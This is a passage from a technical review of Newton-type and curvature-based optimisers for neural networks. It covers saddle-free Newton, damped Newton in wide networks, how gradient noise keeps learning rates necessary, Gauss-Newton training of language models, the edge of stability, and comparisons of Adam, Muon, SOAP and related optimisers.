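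Exact saddle-free Newton reached the lowest training loss in the first comparison, over 50 random starts, but it progressed more slowly than Adam and KFAC, even per step. KFAC uses a positive semidefinite curvature matrix that it approximates layer by layer. Oldewage and colleagues then added KFAC's automatic adjustment of the learning rate, momentum and damping to saddle-free Newton, along with its running average of the curvature matrix. This version converged much faster and had the lowest training and test losses of all the methods. The first version had required a search over the learning rate, the momentum and two constants for handling eigenvalues near zero, so correcting the signs of the eigenvalues had not removed the need for tuning.

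The scalable version, based on a truncated series, did worse than the exact one. On three larger image datasets, two of them with an 18-layer ResNet, it performed close to the other methods but was not the best on any. Adding terms to the series improved the results on the energy task but not reliably on the larger networks, where repeated multiplication by a badly conditioned Hessian accumulates numerical errors.

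### Why Newton's method works on very wide networks

Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit*, prove that damped Newton can reach zero training loss on very wide networks. Their network has one hidden layer of N units,

f(x) = N^(−β) Σ cᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

with β between ½ and 1, a smooth bounded activation σ such as tanh, and squared error as the loss. The damping is γ/N^(2β−1), where γ is a positive constant.

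All N units can move together to change the output by a fixed amount. If each moves by δ, the output changes by about N^(−β) · N · δ, so δ only has to be about N^(β−1), which goes to zero as N grows. The network's curvature changes the output by a further N^(−β) · N · δ², which is also about N^(β−1). In the limit, the features therefore stay as they were at the start, the output becomes linear in the weights, and the squared error becomes quadratic in them.

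The training errors then follow a simple rule. Let K be the neural tangent kernel, a matrix with one row and one column per training example that measures how similarly the weights affect each pair of outputs. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue k, each step multiplies the error by

1 − ηk/(k + γ).

This has the same form as the factor for a damped step near a critical point, but here every k is positive. η must be less than 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest values of k/(k + γ) for training to converge. Each value is below 1, so the limit is above 1 and a full step is always allowed. With γ = 0 and η = 1, the factor is zero for every k and one step fits all the data.

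Gradient descent instead multiplies the error along each eigenvector of K by 1 − ηk at every step, where k is the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.001, gradient descent with η = 1 needs about 4,600 steps to reduce the slower error to 1%. Damped Newton with γ = 0.001 and η = 1 halves that error at every step, so it needs seven steps.

The one-step result applies only to the infinitely wide network. A finite network still has some negative curvature, and the theorem for finite widths requires γ > 0 and a fixed number of steps. The negative curvature shrinks as N^(−β) and the damping as N^(−(2β−1)), so their ratio shrinks as N^(β−1). With β = 0.52, the value Riedl and colleagues used in their experiments, N^(β−1) is 0.33 for 10 units and 0.036 for 1,000. In a wide enough network, the damping outweighs all the negative curvature, and the damped Hessian stays positive definite throughout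 training with high probability.

Rowan's networks don't meet several of these conditions. They have two hidden layers instead of one, with only ten units in each, and are trained with too little damping to make the Hessian positive definite near the saddle. The physics-informed loss also depends on derivatives of the output, which the theorem doesn't cover. Width matters most, because Rowan's runs reach the saddle by changing the features until they are orthogonal to the target. The infinitely wide network's features cannot change and are not orthogonal to the target, so its gradient is not zero when its output is zero at the start of training.

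The theorem also assumes that no two inputs lie on the same line through the origin. All one-dimensional inputs lie on one such line, including those in the experiments by Rowan and by Riedl and colleagues. The assumption is probably stronger than necessary, since each unit has a bias.

### Runs in which the exact Hessian worked

Riedl and colleagues also trained a network of 1,000 tanh units, with 3,000 weights, on 128 points from the sum of a straight line and four sine waves. Averaged over 100 random starts, damped Newton lowered the loss considerably faster than gradient descent and Adam, both per step and in computing time. Gradient descent and Adam used learning rates chosen from between 10⁻⁴ and 10.

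The Newton runs used exact Hessian-vector products and conjugate gradients, with safeguards that Rowan's runs lacked. The damping started at 10⁻⁴. If a step lowered the loss, the program accepted it and multiplied the damping by 0.8. Otherwise, it restored the old weights and doubled the damping, so fourteen rejections in a row at the start would raise it to about 1.6. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these rules from the effect of width. Rejecting steps that don't lower the loss isn't enough to avoid saddles, since the two-weight network can converge to one while the loss falls at every step.

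Other methods for differential equations use the exact Hessian of small networks, with modifications. *Efficient Shallow Ritz Method For 1D Diffusion Problems* (2024) separates the output weights from the inner ones. Each round solves a linear system exactly for the output weights, then takes one damped Newton step in the inner weights. After each exact solve, the loss is no higher than it would be with all output weights at zero. *Efficient Shallow Ritz Method* (2026) extends the approach to equations with a cubic term, for which the output weights no longer solve a linear system, and derives the Hessian block by block.

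*Variational Boosting for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) computes the whole Hessian with one backward pass per column, and describes this as feasible only for small models. It adds damping when eigenvalues are small or negative and limits the step with a trust region. Unlike the usual trust-region method, it applies every step, even a bad one, and uses the ratio of actual to predicted decrease only to set the next radius.

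### Do quasi-Newton methods succeed because they avoid the true Hessian?

Rowan concludes that quasi-Newton methods such as BFGS work because they fail to approximate the true Hessian, and that the exact inverse would not be useful even if it took no computation. The first claim is right about negative eigenvalues, because the safeguards in BFGS keep its steps pointing downhill. *From Non-Convex Self-Concordant Regularization to Scalable Quasi-Newton Training of PINNs* (2026) calls such safeguards essential for physics-informed networks, because part of these networks' curvature can be positive or negative.

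Dauphin and colleagues argued that BFGS cannot escape saddle points because it ignores directions of negative curvature, but the torus runs contradict this. A positive-definite matrix can still move the weights down a direction of negative curvature if the gradient has a component along it.

The second claim is too strong. Saddle-free Newton uses the exact Hessian and changes only the signs of its negative eigenvalues. In the experiment by Oldewage and colleagues, the exact version did better than the approximation, so approximating the Hessian was a disadvantage once the signs were right. The 1,000-unit network shows that exact curvature can also be useful with adaptive damping, but the theory behind that experiment gives no reason to prefer the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix, because the difference between their steps vanishes as the network gets wider.

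Rowan's experiments were also very small. Nine failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and four failures in five runs are compatible with any rate from about 28% up. Rowan compared Newton's method with BFGS and saddle-free Newton only on the two-weight torus, so the network runs don't show how those two alternatives would have done on the same tasks.

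All the targets were sine waves that average to zero, so constant features were orthogonal to them. If a target had a nonzero average, constant features could not produce a saddle in these networks, though other features orthogonal to the target still could. Adding an output bias would let constant features give a zero gradient for any target, because the network could output the target's average everywhere with all other output weights at zero.

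## Does large-scale minibatch training still need a learning rate?

Minibatch training needs a learning rate even on an exact quadratic with a known Hessian, because the gradient itself is noisy. Write the minibatch gradient as g + ξ, where the noise ξ averages zero and has covariance matrix Σ. With e = θ − θ* and g = He, a Newton step gives

e ← e − ηH⁻¹(He + ξ) = (1 − η)e − ηH⁻¹ξ.

At η = 1, the step removes all of the previous error and moves the weights to θ* − H⁻¹ξ, where ξ is the minibatch's gradient noise. The next minibatch has different noise, so the next full step moves the weights to a different point that is, on average, no closer to the minimum θ*.

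### How a smaller rate averages out the noise

Let V be the covariance of the error e. If the noise in each minibatch is independent of earlier batches, one step changes V to

(1 − η)²V + η²H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹.

This is the Newton case of a formula that Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, prove for any preconditioner. Since 1 − (1 − η)² = η(2 − η), V stops changing at

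V = η/(2 − η) · H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹.

A smaller η reduces this variance but also slows the approach to the minimum.

| Learning rate η | Long-run variance, as a multiple of H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹ | Steps to shrink the starting error to 1%, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 459 |

Each minibatch gives a noisy estimate of where the minimum is, θ* − H⁻¹ξ. A full step jumps to the latest estimate, while a step with η = 0.1 goes a tenth of the way there, so the weights become a running average of the estimates. In the long run, this average is as accurate as a plain average of 19 estimates, or (2 − η)/η in general. Full steps with batches 19 times as large would have the same variance. If η is 1/t at step t, the weights equal the plain average of all t estimates, and the variance falls as 1/t. The Hessian can't replace this averaging, because even a perfect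 H⁻¹ still multiplies the gradient noise.

*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) obtains the same factor η/(2 − η) and extends it to momentum. At η = 0.1, adding momentum of 0.9 raises the factor from 0.053 to 0.51, because momentum applies each gradient repeatedly, with a total weight of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

Newton's method is more sensitive to noise than gradient descent in flat directions. If the noise in each gradient component has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the valley 0.1x₁² + 2x₂², full Newton steps divide that noise by the curvatures 0.2 and 4, so the standard deviation is 0.5 in x₁ and 0.025 in x₂. Gradient descent with a learning rate of η = 0.25 has the same standard deviation in x₂ but only 0.08 in x₁, because it moves slowly in that direction and so averages many gradients. Its long-run loss is 0.0019, compared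 with 0.026 for full Newton steps. Newton's method with η = 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.0014 and still shrinks the starting error to 1% in 44 steps, about half as many as gradient descent needs.

### Noise in the curvature

A Hessian computed on a minibatch is noisy too, and inverting it amplifies the errors in small eigenvalues. Suppose the true curvature along a direction is 0.01, and half the batches give 0.001 and the other half 0.019. The estimate is unbiased, but its inverse averages 526 instead of 100, so the step is too long on average. In a direction with curvature 10, the same error changes the step by less than 0.1%.

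Meterez and colleagues describe a similar problem in Adam. The weights for a rare word can go many batches without a gradient, like those of an inactive neuron. When the word appears again, Adam divides its gradient by a number close to zero, which can cause a spike.

In the steepest directions, minibatch estimates of curvature are instead too high. In *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) took a fully trained image classifier and found the 100 directions of highest curvature on a batch of 512 images. The curvature along those directions was roughly ten times as high on that batch as on the full training set. This happens because the directions were selected for their high curvature on that batch, which is partly due to the particular images in it. On other batches, the curvature along the same directions was close to the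 full-data value.

If a minibatch overestimates the curvature in some direction tenfold, a full Newton step removes only a tenth of the error in that direction. Setting η = 10 would fix this, but it would multiply the error by −9 in any direction where the curvature estimate is correct. Slopes measured on a minibatch have a similar bias. Tatzel and colleagues ran conjugate gradients on one batch and found that most of the search directions, though all downhill on that batch, pointed uphill on the full data.

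### A Gauss-Newton experiment on language models

Very large batches remove most of this noise, and Abreu and colleagues used them to test how far better curvature information could speed up language-model training. They trained models with 45 million and 150 million weights, built on Meta's LLaMA design, on a collection of web text. Each run began with a short warm-up using AdamW. After that, every Gauss-Newton step had three parts:

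- replace the network with its linear approximation at the current weights, and cross-entropy with a quadratic
- minimise the resulting quadratic loss approximately, using many small steps of another optimiser
- move toward the result by the fraction that gives the lowest true loss, chosen from five values between 1 and ¼.

Minimising that quadratic gives the Gauss-Newton step without storing or inverting the matrix. The inner optimiser was Muon, which sets all the singular values of each weight matrix's update to about 1. For the larger model, each inner step used about 131,000 tokens, so an outer step on 240 million tokens contained about 1,800 inner steps.

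The main test counted the outer steps that the 150-million-weight model needed to reach a validation loss of 3.25. The batches were so large that enlarging them further would not have reduced the number of steps. Gauss-Newton took 54 steps, and SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates computed separately for each weight matrix, took 292. Muon on its own took about 16 times as many steps as Gauss-Newton. A layerwise version of Gauss-Newton, which ignores how weights in different layers interact, took 78 steps, so most of the gain doesn't require curvature information across layers.

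These counts measure sequential updates, not total work. At 240 million tokens per step, 54 steps use about 13 billion tokens, more than four times the 3 billion that Abreu and colleagues treat as the normal budget for this model.

With the budget fixed at 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton's advantage depended on batch size. Up to about 4 million tokens per batch, Gauss-Newton and SOAP reached similar losses. At 120 million, Gauss-Newton reached 3.45 in only 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4. AdamW reached a lower loss than both of these runs, 3.4, when it took many more steps on batches of 1.2 million tokens. This pattern fits the noise formula, since a better curvature matrix helps most when the batch has already averaged out most of the noise.

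### Where the overshoot came from

The line search was essential for stable training. Abreu and colleagues also tested a variant that used the same linear approximation of the network but kept the exact cross-entropy. This variant reached almost the same losses and needed no line search.

The quadratic approximation of cross-entropy is more likely to be the main cause of the overshoot than the linear approximation of the network, because both versions ignore the network's curvature. The quadratic approximation also makes Newton's method overshoot in logistic regression. In the two-weight network with squared error, by contrast, linearising the network caused all the overshoot.

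The comparison is imperfect because the two versions worked best with different inner learning-rate schedules and neither solved its inner problem exactly. Stopping the inner optimization early also limits how far the weights can move, which may have hidden some overshoot in the cross-entropy version.

The layerwise version needed even smaller fractions in its line search, down to about 0.04. The two-weight network shows one possible reason. Each weight is a layer, and the layerwise step chooses each one as if the other stayed fixed. On the line a = b, each weight alone would have to move to 1/a to make the output 1. Both move at once, so the step is

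a → 1/a,

which takes 0.9 to 1.11 and then back to 0.9, forever. Going only half as far gives ½(a + 1/a), the full Gauss-Newton step for both layers together.

The line search replaced a preset learning rate for the outer step, but Muon still needed one for the inner steps. For the larger model, Abreu and colleagues tuned it by hand between 0.003 and 0.1. They also had to choose its schedule. A single decay over the whole run worked better at small and medium batches, while restarting the decay at every outer step could help at large ones. With 1.2 million tokens per batch, an outer step contains only about nine inner steps, which is too few to get near the quadratic's minimum, so Muon's learning rate largely determines how far the weights move.

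### Curvature that follows the learning rate

On a fixed quadratic, one could measure λmax and choose η just below 2/λmax. In a neural network, however, λmax depends on the learning rate used so far in training. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani et al., 2022) explains that under gradient descent on the full training set, λmax usually rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. With η = 0.01 it settles near 200, and with η = 0.02 near 100. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss keeps falling over longer periods, though not at every step.

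Why the curvature rises in the first place is still poorly understood, but the two-weight network shows how a large learning rate can push it back down. Let r = ab − 1 be the error in the output. One step of gradient descent changes a² − b² to

(a² − b²)(1 − η²r²).

As long as ηr is small, each oscillation makes the two weights more equal in size. This lowers the curvature a² + b² of the nearest minimum on the curve ab = 1.

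For example, with η = 0.2, the highest stable curvature is 10. Suppose a run starts at (4, 0.3), near a minimum with curvature 16. The output error goes from 0.2 to −0.44, 0.97, −2.1, 4.2 and −5.7. On a quadratic, this oscillation would keep growing forever, but here the next step brings the error to −0.23, and the weights then settle at a minimum with curvature 2.3.

Full Newton steps from the same starting point keep the ratio of the weights fixed and converge to a minimum with curvature 13.4. With an exact positive-definite Hessian, the preconditioned curvature is 1 in every direction, so the stability limit is η = 2 however sharp the loss is. Sharpness therefore does not make Newton's method unstable and push it away from sharp minima.

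### Why Adam's threshold is 38

For a preconditioned method, the relevant curvature is the largest eigenvalue of P^½HP^½, where P is the preconditioner. Without momentum the threshold is again 2/η. Adam also averages its gradients, with weight β on the old average and 1 − β on the new gradient. Along a direction with preconditioned curvature λ, and with P held fixed, the position x then follows

x_{t+1} = [1 + β − (1 − β)ηλ]x_t − βx_{t−1}.

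At the edge of stability, x flips sign at every step without changing size. Substituting x_{t+1} = x_{t−1} = −x_t gives

λ = (2 + 2β)/((1 − β)η),

which is 38/η for the usual β = 0.9. The threshold is so much higher than 2/η because gradients of alternating sign largely cancel in the average.

Cohen and colleagues found that this calculation applies to Adam even though its preconditioner changes during training. In full-batch training of image networks, the preconditioned curvature settled near 38/η for a range of learning rates, and near the corresponding thresholds for seven other adaptive methods. At extremely small learning rates, the curvature sometimes levelled off below the threshold. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) derives an equivalent condition and links violations of it to spikes in the loss.

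With Adam, unlike gradient descent, the curvature of the loss itself usually keeps rising at the edge of stability, because the preconditioner adapts and shrinks the steps in directions that have become steep. Adam can therefore enter sharp regions that gradient descent with the same stability limit cannot.

### The edge of stability in language models

Cai and colleagues tested for the edge of stability in more than 100 language-model training runs. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, damped to remove negative curvature, and ran the optimiser on it at several multiples of the training run's learning rate. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate and diverged at 1.2 times. At many checkpoints, the rate above which the simulation diverged was similarly close to the actual rate.

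After an abrupt cut in the learning rate, the critical rate was higher than the new training rate. It could fall back to the training rate as training continued, but after a large enough cut it stayed well above the training rate for the rest of the run. At very high learning rates, the critical rate was instead below the training rate. With a peak rate of 0.04, it averaged only about a tenth of the training rate, and the final loss was worse.

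Noise lowers the stability limit as well. Suppose that the curvature along a direction varies from batch to batch, with mean h and variance v/B for batch size B. The mean squared error then shrinks only if

η < 2h/(h² + v/B).

For large batches, the highest stable learning rate is the usual 2/h, where h is the mean curvature. For small batches, it is about 2hB/v, where B is the batch size and v is the variance of the curvature, so halving the batch halves the limit. Meterez and colleagues give an example in which the curvature is 1 or 3 with equal probability. With a batch size of one, the limit is 0.8, whereas it would be 1 if the curvature were always 2.

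The two groups disagree about small batches. Cai and colleagues found that the edge disappears below a certain batch size. Meterez and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size by factors of up to four, and found that training was within a factor of two of instability even at a batch size of one sequence. The boundary depended on the ratio η/B at batch sizes of 1 and 64, as the formula predicts for noisy curvature, but only on η at 1,024.

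Meterez and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the simulations. Cai and colleagues ran theirs for at most 50 steps, which cover very few tokens at small batch sizes, so a slow instability would not have had time to appear. This is plausible, but Meterez and colleagues' own test depended on holding Adam's preconditioner fixed and removing the most extreme 1% of sequences, because nearly every setting diverged otherwise.

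Both studies show that, at least for medium and large batches, the curvature depends partly on the learning rate. Changing the rate changes the curvature at later steps, so a single measurement of the Hessian can't determine the best rate for a whole run.

### The learning rate in current optimisers

Adam-style methods are still the most common in language-model pretraining, according to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), partly because they are easy to split across many machines. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon use the matrix structure of each layer, and Sophia estimates the Hessian's diagonal. For a weight matrix with gradient G, each method multiplies its update, shown below, by a learning rate.

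| Optimiser | Update before the learning rate |
|---|---|
| Adam | running average of G, divided entry by entry by the root of a running average of G² |
| Shampoo | L^(−¼) G R^(−¼), where L and R are sums of past GGᵀ and GᵀG |
| SOAP | Adam's update, computed in the eigenvectors of Shampoo's L and R |
| Muon | running average of G, with all singular values set to about 1 |
| Sophia | running average of G, divided by a positive estimate of the Hessian's diagonal, then clipped |

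The first three build their preconditioners from squares or products such as GGᵀ, which cannot have negative eigenvalues, and Sophia puts a positive floor under its curvature estimates. So negative curvature cannot make any of these methods reverse a gradient component, as it does in Newton's method. Muon has no explicit curvature matrix, but it is closely related to Shampoo. If Shampoo builds its preconditioners from a single gradient with singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ, then L^(−¼) is US^(−½)Uᵀ and R^(−¼) is VS^(−½)Vᵀ. Its update is then UVᵀ, the same as Muon's without momentum.

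The singular values in S have cancelled, so the length of this update doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. For a single weight, the update is the gradient's sign, and the weight moves by η however far it is from the minimum. Unlike a Newton step, this update doesn't get shorter as the weights approach the minimum, so with a fixed η the weight keeps oscillating around the minimum at a distance of up to η. The learning rate therefore sets the length of the step and has to fall during training for the weights to settle.

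Better preconditioners improve results. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) compares optimisers on language models of three sizes. The last two columns are for the largest model.

| Optimiser | Loss, 124M weights | Loss, 350M | Loss, 760M | Optimiser memory vs AdamW | Time per step vs AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.370 | 3.040 | 2.847 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 3.313 | 2.998 | 2.806 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
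| SOAP | 3.305 | 2.983 | 2.791 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

SOAP has the lowest loss at every size, but its lead over Muon is small and each of its steps takes twice as long. Results differ in other comparisons of SOAP and Muon, which *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) attributes partly to numerical settings, such as how often SOAP updates its eigenvectors. Estimating the Hessian's diagonal has not clearly helped. Abreu and colleagues cite results by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which Sophia performed about as well as AdamW.

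These gains also depend on tuning and on whether the optimizers get equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained small language and image models with AdamW and Muon from the same starting weights. Muon won every comparison on equal data, but AdamW won on language when training time was equal, because Muon's own computations took more than half of its training time. Using one randomly chosen group of settings instead of the best one worsened Muon's validation results by 13.7% on average, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

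In fine-tuning, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's. Above that rate, Muon's loss rose quickly, while AdamW's stayed flat across the range tested. Muon's advantage at its best rate was at most 0.012, so using AdamW's learning rate would have erased it. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites a similar result for pretraining, that the gains from matrix preconditioners can disappear if the learning rate and weight decay don't scale correctly with the model.

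Some methods choose the learning rate automatically without using curvature. Prodigy, one of the optimisers surveyed in *Towards Guided Descent* (Nagwekar, 2025), estimates how far the starting weights are from a solution and scales Adam's steps to match. This estimate can replace a manual search for the initial rate, but it doesn't account for gradient noise, so the steps still have to shrink late in training.
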